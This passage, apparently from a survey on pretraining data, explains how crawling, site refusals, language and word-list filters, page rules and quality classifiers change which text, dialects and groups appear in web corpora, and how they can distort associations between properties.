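This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The scaling results come from one family of models, and the way those models were trained may be part of the cause. As Kamath and colleagues note, a model can often match a picture with its caption while ignoring everything except the main subject. LLaVA-1.5, which writes answers instead of matching captions, improved from 38% to 62% on spatial questions when its size nearly doubled, but improved little or not at all on the other types of question. The best proprietary models in the test, all from 2024, scored above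 90% on everything except negation, where the best score was 65%. Because their developers keep the training data secret, the effect of scale on these scores cannot be separated from the effect of deliberately collecting better captions.

Most of these results concern missing kinds of information rather than distorted associations, but negation is partly an exception. Suppose the target population is all the true sentences that someone could write about a picture. Many of them mention a parrot that isn't in the picture, such as "there is no parrot". Hardly anyone writes such sentences, so in actual captions the word "parrot" is an excellent sign of the bird. A model that learned this association and ignored the word "not" would choose "a dog that is not brown" as the caption for a brown dog. OpenCLIP's results fit this description. Its score on negated attributes was roughly 100 minus its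 score on recognizing attributes, which is why it did worse than guessing.

The best evidence that people's habits cause the omissions comes from an experiment. Kamath and colleagues had paid annotators caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets. COCO's did not ask for any of the four kinds of information, while those of LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set themselves and asked for all four kinds. This table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind:

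| | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same, so differences between them cannot explain the results. A lack of space cannot explain the results either. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, they gave counts and positions about twice as often, but none of their 50 captions contained a negation or an order in time. People can evidently supply this information, but they rarely do unless asked.

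### Who gets written about

Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Gordon and Van Durme quote its founder, Douglas Lenat, who explained that all the people in the database from earlier times were famous. An obscure person born in 1970 may leave some trace in writing, but one born in 1670 almost never does. Fame and birth date therefore jointly affect whether a person is recorded, so a database of recorded people links early birth to fame.

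Wikipedia has a milder version of the same pattern. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) measures how notable people are by the number of language editions that cover them. The average is lower for people born later, because Wikipedia includes more people of only local importance from recent times.

Gender and birth date also act together to affect who gets a Wikipedia biography. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) found that 15.5% of Wikipedia biographies were about women, and that the share was consistently higher than this for people born from 1943 onwards. Since about half of the people born in any year are female, women's share would be the same for every birth year if gender and birth date each multiplied a person's chance of a biography by its own factor. The share varies, so the cross ratio is not one. For example, if women had 10% of the biographies for one birth year and 20% for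 a later one, the cross ratio between being female and being born in the later year would be 2.25.

Whether this counts as a spurious association depends on the target population. A model's association between early dates and men is wrong for everyone who was alive then, but it may be accurate for those who were allowed to become ambassadors. The selection includes the barriers that kept women out of the positions that earn people biographies, as well as the choices of Wikipedia's editors. The figures are more than a decade old, but they support the first step of the mechanism that McMilin proposed for pronouns in sentences about 1953, since anyone who was a teenager that year was born before 1943.

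Wikipedia's editors may be more likely to leave out a woman of borderline notability than a comparable man. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* reports that, among people born after 1600, the women in Wikipedia are slightly more notable than the men. Such a bias would produce this difference even if women and men were equally notable in the population. A comparison with Britannica by Reagle and Rhue (2011), described in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015), is consistent with this explanation. Wikipedia had more biographies of women in total, but its omissions were less balanced between women and men, particularly among lesser-known people. The evidence is indirect, because the number of language editions, which is used to measure notability, also depends on editors.

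### News and published research

Terrorism causes less than 0.001% of deaths in the United States but accounts for 18% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of deaths. Heart disease causes 29% of deaths and gets 4.1% of the coverage. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) reports these figures from Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, which compares deaths and news coverage in 2023. The figures imply that a death from terrorism gets over 100,000 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. If coverage depended only on the cause of death, a model could learn badly wrong frequencies from the news, but selection would not create an association between the cause and, say, the victim's age.

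News coverage of a disaster depends on both where it happens and how severe it is. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Eisensee and Strömberg that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media. Suppose each region has 1,000 disasters, 100 of them very deadly. In Eastern Europe, American media cover all the very deadly disasters and half of the others, but in Africa they cover half of the very deadly ones and 1% of the others. Very deadly disasters would then make up 18% of the covered disasters in Eastern Europe and 85% of those in Africa. A model trained on this coverage could learn that disasters in Africa are usually catastrophic, although both regions in the example have the same number of very deadly disasters.

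Comparisons of news with disaster records often measure only the share of events in each category, such as region. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) finds that 46% of the landslides in German news were in the Global North, against 14% and 24% in two outside sources. Testing whether the news also distorts the association between place and severity would require comparing the percentages of small and large landslides that were reported in each region.

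Research papers go through a similar selection. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published. Strong results are therefore overrepresented in print. Selection can also create an association between study size and findings. If journals published large studies whatever they found but small studies only when they found an effect, small studies in print would report effects more often than large ones.

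Models' answers may already show something like publication bias. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models research puzzles from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had them propose hypotheses. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that one thing has no effect on another, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

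Bao and colleagues suggest that models may propose few null hypotheses because null results go unpublished. Another possible explanation is that developers train models to please their users, who may prefer positive predictions. But models without that later training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses, which counts against this explanation. Models may also lose rare forms of reasoning when they compress their training data, in which case null hypotheses might be scarce in their answers even if journals published every result. The experiment did not vary what the models had read, so it doesn't show how much of the shortage comes from publication.

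### Which pages Common Crawl fetches

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes copies of two to three billion web pages about once a month. Most open pretraining corpora start from these copies. Three Common Crawl researchers point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*).

The crawler cannot fetch every address it knows, so it ranks them with a measure called harmonic centrality. For a host x (roughly, a website), this is:

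H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other hosts y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x, and hosts with no path to x add nothing. If three hosts link directly to x and ten more can reach it in two steps, its centrality is 3 + 10/2 = 8. The ranking influences which hosts the crawler visits and how many pages it takes from each.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated different crawl orders on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. When the crawl was limited to a tenth of the pages, visiting the most central hosts first covered 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .de), while a random order covered 422. Link-based ranking therefore reduces the range of domains, at least when the crawl can fetch only a small share of the pages.

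Favouring well-linked sites in a crawl could also distort associations. A site in a small language has fewer sites in the same language that might link to it. Suppose a government ministry's site attracts enough links to be crawled in any language, while a hobbyist's site does so only in English. Small languages would then be associated with official prose in the crawl, even if people wrote about their hobbies equally often in every language. Ostendorff finds that link centrality varies with language, but testing this example would also require comparing official and amateur sites within each language.

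Ranking sites by links does not necessarily exclude unreliable ones. *A Golden Age* (2023) found that the conspiracy-theory websites in Common Crawl had above-average centrality in early 2021. The comparison covers only the 446 such sites that appeared in the crawl, so it omits any that were too obscure for the crawler to find.

Overall, Common Crawl does not fetch a larger share of the pages on sites that score well with quality classifiers. Across 5.7 million hosts, Ostendorff found a correlation of −0.08 between how fully the crawler covered a host and the share of its pages that passed a quality filter. Many of the good pages it missed were on the sites of news publishers and scholarly repositories, and an estimated 23% were on .uk sites. The relationship could still be strong for some kinds of host, or there could be opposite relationships that cancel out.

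A pooled correlation can have the wrong sign. Ostendorff reports that centrality had a correlation of −0.083 with one quality classifier's scores across all hosts, but +0.064 among English-language hosts. The classifier gives non-English hosts much higher scores, and centrality also varies with language, so language is a confounder and the right correction is to compare hosts in the same language. Both correlations are tiny, but they are an example of a reversal in crawl data that comes from a confounder rather than a collider.

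### Pages that disappear

Some pages vanish before the crawler reaches them. Paris and colleagues model this by treating the web as an urn. Each crawl draws a share c of the addresses at random. A share α of all addresses then survives until the next crawl, and new ones replace the rest. A page enters the record if the first crawl catches it, or if that crawl misses it and the page survives long enough for a later one to do so. Adding up these chances gives:

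P(ever fetched) = c / (1 − α(1 − c))

If each crawl catches 30% of addresses, a page with a 98% chance of surviving from one crawl to the next has a 96% chance of being caught eventually. A page with only a 50% chance of surviving has a 46% chance of being caught. Pooling many crawls therefore mostly increases coverage of pages that last.

Common Crawl's records from 2020 to 2025 did not fit a model in which each crawl draws at random from a single pool of addresses. Paris and colleagues got a better fit by dividing the addresses into a permanent core of well-linked ones, which every crawl fetches, and a shell of short-lived ones. If the core were 10% of the web and each crawl caught 30% of the shell, the core would make up 27% of every crawl. Removing duplicates across crawls would reduce this overrepresentation but could not recover short-lived pages that every crawl had missed.

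Dead links can also distort an association, depending on why pages disappear. If newspapers took down stories that turned out to be false, while rumour sites never took anything down, a crawl some years later would exaggerate the difference in accuracy between the two.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to comply, but major AI crawlers generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60% of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away entirely, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites. For Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, the figures were 48% and 3%.

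Misinformation sites made up 13% of the sites with a valid file, but they would make up about 23% of the sites CCBot could still visit if it obeyed all these refusals. This could change what a model learns about a disputed claim even if no site changed its position. Suppose 100 reputable sites deny a rumour and 20 misinformation sites repeat it. At these refusal rates, the share of accessible sites that repeat the rumour would rise from 17% to 27%.

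These figures describe sites' stated wishes, not the contents of any corpus. Developers may license articles from publishers that refuse crawlers, and older crawls still contain pages collected before the refusals. Some sites also block crawlers by refusing to send them pages, and the difference between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear for this kind of blocking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that about a quarter of each group appeared to block Anthropic's ClaudeBot, while 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites blocked another Anthropic crawler.

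At any one date, refusal rates for the two groups show a changed mix, because they measure how survival depends on a single property, reliability. But the rates also changed over time, and at very different speeds. In September 2023, 4.8% of the reputable sites and 1.0% of the misinformation sites refused CCBot. By May 2025 the figures were 48.3% and 3.1%. Reliability and date therefore affect survival jointly. The pass rates for reputable sites fell from 0.952 to 0.517, and those for misinformation sites from 0.990 to 0.969, so the cross ratio between being reputable and belonging to the later crawl is:

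(0.517 × 0.990) / (0.952 × 0.969) = 0.56

If CCBot obeyed every refusal and both reputable and unreliable sites kept publishing at the same rate, the odds that an accessible news site was reputable would be 44% lower in the later crawl than in the earlier one. In a corpus that pooled the two crawls, recent news would come from unreliable sources more often than older news would, even though the sources had not changed.

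## What language, word-list and rule filters remove

Most of a raw crawl is text that the developers of an English language model do not want, such as pages in other languages, menus, spam and strings of product codes. They usually begin with filters that need little enough computation to run on billions of pages, including language identifiers, lists of forbidden words, and rules about a page's length, repetition and symbols. One such filter can remove most of a crawl. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that, when each was applied alone, an English filter left 28% of the text, a repetition rule left 45% and a rule about common words left 50%.

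### How a page passes or fails

A language identifier is a small classifier that splits a page into words or short runs of letters, adds up the evidence each piece gives for each language, and turns the totals into probabilities. Developers keep the page if the probability of English is above some cutoff. The training data for the first LLaMA models was filtered with the identifier fastText at a cutoff of 0.5. The RefinedWeb corpus used fastText with a cutoff of 0.65, which would exclude a page that scored 0.6 and passed LLaMA's filter. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl, used a cutoff of 0.99 with a different identifier, langdetect. That cutoff is less strict than it sounds, because langdetect gives most pages either a very high or a very low score.

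The language identifier usually gives one score to the whole page, so a page with an English text followed by its Chinese translation can fail the filter even if the English is faultless.

Word lists are simpler filters. C4's developers dropped every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of the page's length or the word's meaning in context. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

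The best-known page rules come from Gopher, a 2021 language model, and a page must pass all of them. The last column of this table gives the percentage of pages that failed each rule in a large test described below. Some pages failed several rules.

| Rule | A page passes if | Pages that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Repetition | repeated lines and phrases stay below set limits | 13.4% |
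| Common words | it contains at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | 9.7% |
| Letters | more than 80% of its words contain a letter | 3.5% |
| Ellipses | fewer than 30% of its lines end in one | 1.1% |
| Word length | its words average 3 to 10 characters | 0.9% |
| Symbols | it has less than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | 0.1% |
| Bullet points | fewer than 90% of its lines start with one | 0.04% |

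The repetition rule sets several limits. For example, repeated lines may make up at most 30% of a page's lines, and the page's most common two-word phrase may make up at most 20% of its characters.

A shop's page might read "Sterling silver moonstone ring, £45. Free delivery. Add to basket." It fails the length rule because it has only ten words, and the common-words rule because "to" is the only word from the list. Many pages about jewellery look like this, so these rules can remove them even though neither rule refers to jewellery.

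### Ten filters and ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used websites' "about" pages, where people and organisations describe themselves, to study whose pages such filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, and took one other page at random from each site. From the "about" pages they extracted each site's topic (one of 50 clusters of similar pages), whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation, the individual's occupations and other roles, and a country. They could assign a country to 63% of the sites, and a hand check suggested that about 91% of these labels were right. They then ran ten filters on the randomly chosen pages.

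The Gopher rules removed these percentages of pages:

| Grouped by | Least removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Role | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Owner | Individuals, 26% | Organisations, 28% |

Topic mattered far more than region. A third of the fashion pages failed the length rule, a quarter failed the repetition rule and a fifth failed the common-words rule. When Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from clusters like the fashion one, they found mostly product names and specifications, which had probably accompanied pictures. Art and photography sites also lost 35% of their pages. The rules tend to remove pages on subjects that people present in pictures, even though none of them filters by subject.

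Region had a larger effect on the four language identifiers' scores. Lucy and colleagues compared the identifiers by removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, or slightly fewer when many pages tied. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about industrial equipment, whose pages scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers after the researchers adjusted for topic, length and type of owner. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. On others, the identifiers misclassified English as another language because the text contained many names of local people, places and products. A country's wealth did not predict its scores when the researchers excluded China.

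The other five filters score a page by how closely it resembles reference text that developers consider good. Lucy and colleagues first kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages. A classifier that used pages linked from the forum Reddit as its reference text kept 32% of pages from news and media sites and 43% from game developers. One that used Wikipedia kept 26% of pages in the research and university cluster. When they instead removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, the Reddit-based classifier dropped 31% of home inspectors' pages and the Wikipedia-based one dropped 22% of pages about cleaning and repair services. A page's "quality" score therefore depends partly on how common its subject is in the reference text.

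All five also gave somewhat higher scores to pages by people in prestigious occupations, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. On average, individuals scored better than organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors.

Topic, region, type of owner and page length together explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in the quality scores, so scores still vary widely among pages of the same kind. The study probably understates how much language identifiers remove, because it included only pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English. It also tested each filter separately, whereas developers run them one after another.

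### The word list in C4

The most detailed record of a word list's effects is a 2021 audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, in which Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained. One likely reason is that a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

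Most of the removed pages were not obviously sexual. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters and judged 16 of the clusters, which held 31% of the pages, to be largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Of the identities mentioned on pages, sexual orientation was the most strongly associated with removal, more so than race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

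The audit also compared dialects, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets from places with different racial and ethnic populations:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, so the filter removes pages that use it as a friendly greeting along with pages that use it as an insult. The list also affected the vocabulary of Google's T5 model, which was trained on C4. T5's developers derived the vocabulary from the filtered pages, where "sex" never appeared, so T5 splits the word into the tokens "s" and "ex".

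### What developers do now

Less is known about what developers of the largest models filter today. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about their filtering. Several teams had published their filters, but many later reports described filtering in only a sentence or two. The reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering harmful text from the pretraining data.

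Developers of open corpora still use language identifiers and page rules. The developers of DCLM-Baseline, for example, applied an English filter and Gopher's repetition and common-words rules, then removed duplicates and ran a quality classifier. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a more lenient approach for a corpus of openly licensed text. Its developers used fastText to select English, then set the threshold of a quality classifier for web pages extremely low. To catch badly scanned documents, they estimated the probability of each document's words from word frequencies in a trillion-word collection. Scanning errors produce strings that are rare or absent in that collection, so a document full of them gets a very low probability.

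Some developers, including those of the open corpus Dolma, have replaced word lists with toxicity classifiers, which score a whole passage. These classifiers can also misjudge harmless text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. Word lists also still affect later corpora, because several include C4 and therefore lack whatever its list removed.

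### How much African American English remains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched a dozen open corpora for African American English, which they call African American Language. They used the C4 audit's classifier, which was trained on tweets. It labelled 0.18% of documents as African American English in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only educational pages. Applying the word list to C4 cut the number of documents with this label by 37%, from 447,000 to 281,000.

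These counts are uncertain because the classifier often mislabels other text as African American English. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read about a thousand of the C4 texts. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The C4 audit's figure of 42% therefore describes pages that the classifier labelled as African American English, probably fewer than half of which contain it.

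The judges also thought that 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-made, and others were imitations, such as companies' posts on social media. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which differ from how people talk to each other or to a chatbot. A model trained on many more texts like these could still learn to associate the dialect with songs and advertisements.

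Deas and colleagues then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American English and white mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English pages a lower average score. But the mainstream pages were about 50% longer, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score better on nearly every classifier, so length may explain some of the difference. The averages also don't show how many pages a filter would remove at a given cutoff.

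### The same removal rates can hide opposite distortions

Nearly all of these figures are removal rates for one property at a time, so they show under-representation but not whether the filters distort associations between properties.

Suppose people write 10,000 pages in a dialect and 10,000 in mainstream English, and 10% of the pages in each are abusive. A certain slur appears in 53% of the abusive mainstream pages and 1% of the harmless ones. Speakers of the dialect have reclaimed the word, and it appears in 42% of their pages, whether abusive or harmless. A list that blocks the slur removes 42% of the dialect pages and 6.2% of the mainstream ones, the same rates as in C4. It leaves 580 abusive and 5,220 harmless pages in the dialect, and 470 abusive and 8,910 harmless pages in mainstream English. The cross ratio of pass rates is:

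(0.58 × 0.99) / (0.58 × 0.47) = 2.1

Now 10% of the dialect pages are abusive, compared with 5% of the mainstream ones. The list created an association between the dialect and abuse because it removed abuse efficiently from mainstream English but removed dialect pages whether or not they were abusive.

Suppose instead that the slur appears in 96% of the abusive dialect pages and 36% of the harmless ones. The list still removes 42% of the dialect pages, and the results for mainstream English stay the same. But only 40 of the 5,800 remaining dialect pages (0.7%) are abusive, and the cross ratio is 0.13, so the dialect now appears much less abusive than mainstream English.

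Data from C4 give some indication of which case is closer to the truth. In Deas and colleagues' study, native speakers rated dialect texts from C4 with and without the word list, and judged a larger share inappropriate for a language model to generate in the version without it. So the list did remove inappropriate dialect texts at a higher rate than appropriate ones, unlike in the first example. But the speakers still judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate. The list had often missed these because the writers had misspelled a listed word or replaced letters with asterisks. To get the cross ratio, we would also need ratings of mainstream pages. Even the existing ratings are not very reliable, because the judges agreed only slightly on what was appropriate.

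The same study contains more direct evidence that the list changed an association. In the version of C4 made without the list, the most common dialect feature was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running". In the version made with the list, it was much rarer, and the order of the most frequent features changed. A model trained on the filtered version would therefore have fewer examples of the dialect and would learn a different pattern of how people use it.

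### Studies that measure two properties together

For gender and origin, Stranisci and Hardmeier provide all four removal rates. They found the names of well-known people in Common Crawl and sorted them into men and women, and into Western and "post-colonial" people. The latter group includes some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage that each filter removed, and the cross ratios that follow from these rates:

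| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Cross ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.005 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.002 |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 1.04 |
| Likeness to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.96 |

The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it left the association between gender and origin practically unchanged. The classifier in the last row kept a larger share of the mentions of women than of men, which raised women's share of all mentions from 21% to 25%. Its cross ratio was also close to one, so it too changed the association little.

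This result may not extend to other associations. A word list seems more likely to distort the link between an identity and a subject such as sex or health, where both affect which words appear on the page. The rates also come from sentences about people with Wikipedia entries, but C4's developers dropped whole pages, so the list would have removed more of the mentions.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) reports tests of safety filters for image generators on harmless and toxic prompts, each translated into several dialects with the content unchanged. One filter flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. Another caught 15 percentage points more of the toxic prompts when they were in African American English, while a third caught less of the toxic content when it was in dialect. The direction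 of any distortion of the link between dialect and abuse would therefore depend on the filter. These filters judge short requests for pictures, so the figures do not carry over to web pages, but researchers could run the same test on pretraining filters.

Researchers could also calculate many joint rates from existing data. Lucy and colleagues published their labelled websites and copies of the filters, so anyone could check whether a filter distorts the association between, say, region and topic. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without the word list. The filtered version is a subset of the unfiltered one, so researchers can count how often two properties occur together before and after filtering.

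Comparing how often a filter removes text about different groups requires counting all the text that reached the filter. Stranisci and colleagues' 2026 audit reports that C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. But these rates were calculated only among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, and being flagged by any filter is a collider. Suppose the word list flags 5% of all sentences about each of two groups, and another filter flags a further 1% of sentences about the first group and a further 5% about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate would be 83% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flags the same share of all sentences about each.

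## How quality classifiers select text

After the language, word-list and rule filters, a crawl still contains far more text than developers want, and most of its remaining flaws are hard to express as rules. Developers therefore collect examples of text they consider good and train a classifier to recognize similar text. The classifier gives each page a single score, which determines whether the page goes into the corpus.

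### From reference text to cut-off

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a small set of reference text and train a classifier to distinguish it from randomly chosen web pages. The classifier then scores every page in the crawl, and developers keep the top-scoring share.

The reference text defines what counts as quality. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that for GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes how DCLM-Baseline's developers used machine-written answers to instructions and popular answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum, and kept the top 10% of pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that DCLM-Baseline's reference text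 is mostly questions and answers rather than encyclopedic prose.

FineWeb-Edu's developers trained a small classifier to predict a language model's scores, instead of using reference text. The model, Llama-3-70B, had scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (about 9%), and a threshold of 2 keeps 36%. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu favours sites such as Britannica and phys.org, while DCLM's classifier favours Stack Exchange, Reddit and physics forums.

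GPT-3's developers used a random cut-off for each page instead of a fixed one. They drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than one minus its score. A page with score s therefore passes with probability (2 − s)^−α, where α controls how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, set α to 3. A page that scored 1 was certain to pass, and a page that scored 0 had a one-in-eight chance. Overall, 24% of pages passed.

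Some developers now use the score to decide how many times a page appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on each topic and including the best ones up to seven times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeat rates that vary across twenty quality tiers. The formula for the cross ratio still works for such corpora if the average number of copies replaces the pass rate.

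### The ratio behind the score

The pages a classifier keeps may not resemble the reference text. A short derivation, following Nait Saada and colleagues, shows why.

Write p_ref(x) for the probability of a page x under the reference text, and p_web(x) for its probability under the web text. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of pages from both. Among training pages like x, the share that came from the reference text is:

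s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

An ideal classifier gives this share as its score. If r(x) is the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x), dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives:

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

The score rises with r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. Training on unequal numbers of reference and web pages would multiply r by a constant and leave the ranking unchanged. A page therefore ranks highly if it is much more common in the reference text than on the web, not merely if it is typical of the reference text.

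Now suppose developers keep the top share k of web pages, meaning those whose ratio is at least some threshold τ. Among themselves, these pages have the same proportions as on the web:

p_kept(x) = p_web(x) / k if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Since p_web(x) equals p_ref(x) / r(x), the density of the kept pages is also p_ref(x) / (k × r(x)). This would match the density of the reference text only if no reference text fell below the threshold and every kept page had the same ratio r(x).

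In this invented example, a developer keeps the top 5% of the web:

| Kind of page | Reference text | Web | Ratio r | Kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 20% | 1% | 20 | 20% |
| Tutorials | 30% | 4% | 7.5 | 80% |
| News | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 0% |
| Shop pages | 5% | 65% | 0.08 | 0% |

No news passes the classifier, even though news is the most common kind of reference text. The web has so much news that being news is only weak evidence that a page came from the reference text.

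### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction

Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real models. They filtered web text using five sets of reference text at various levels of strictness, then trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. When the reference text was mathematical web pages, however, accuracy fell again once the filter was very strict.

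For four of the five reference sets, stricter filtering made the models better at predicting the reference text only up to a point, and then made them worse. The exception was ARC-Easy, which the researchers also tried as reference text. This suggests that stricter filtering does not always bring the corpus closer to the reference text. With OpenOrca, a set of answers written by GPT models, and KnowledgePile, a collection of web text rich in facts, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

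To find out why, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile into ten parts by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at the lowest-scoring part. The classifier was in effect also filtering the reference text, favouring the part least like the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this hidden filtering is what improves benchmark results, because reference text that resembles the web is likely to share its faults. To support this, they gave a larger model extra training on the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile, which improved its ARC-Easy results, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not. This shows that the top tenth suits one science benchmark, but not that the rest is bad text. In the invented example, the filtering removes news because it is common, whether or not it is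 well written.

A second experiment tested whether filtering is necessary only because reference text is scarce. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web, which gave them a new reference set large enough to train a language model on directly. They trained a new classifier on that set and kept the top 1% of pages. A language model trained on those pages scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the reference set itself.

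Unlike classifier filtering, importance sampling aims to match the reference text. It draws each web page with a probability proportional to r instead of keeping only the top-ranked pages. In the example above, news would make up 45% of the selected text. Nait Saada and colleagues used a version that groups web pages into clusters and draws from each cluster according to its share of the reference text. Models trained on these pages predicted the reference text better than models trained on classifier-filtered pages. They also did better on ARC-Easy when ARC-Easy was the reference text, but worse when the reference text was OpenOrca.

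The researchers also checked whether the scores ranked text sensibly by quality. They reasoned that a model trained on cleaner text might predict dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling its words. It did not hold when they used a classifier that used OpenOrca to sort pages into bands by score. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5% did, perhaps because the middle bands are more varied.

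These were small models, but Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, found a similar trade-off in models with a billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better, and average accuracy on nine benchmarks:

| Training pages | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12.1 | 51.6% |
| Chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 14.7 | 54.2% |
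| Chosen by DCLM's classifier | 14.0 | 55.1% |

Wettig and colleagues then matched each classifier's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each kind. This gave 84% of the accuracy gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. Much of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore comes from changing how common each kind of page is. Perplexity rose only to 12.9 with FineWeb-Edu's mix, so the classifier's choice of pages within each kind changes the text much more than the mix alone.

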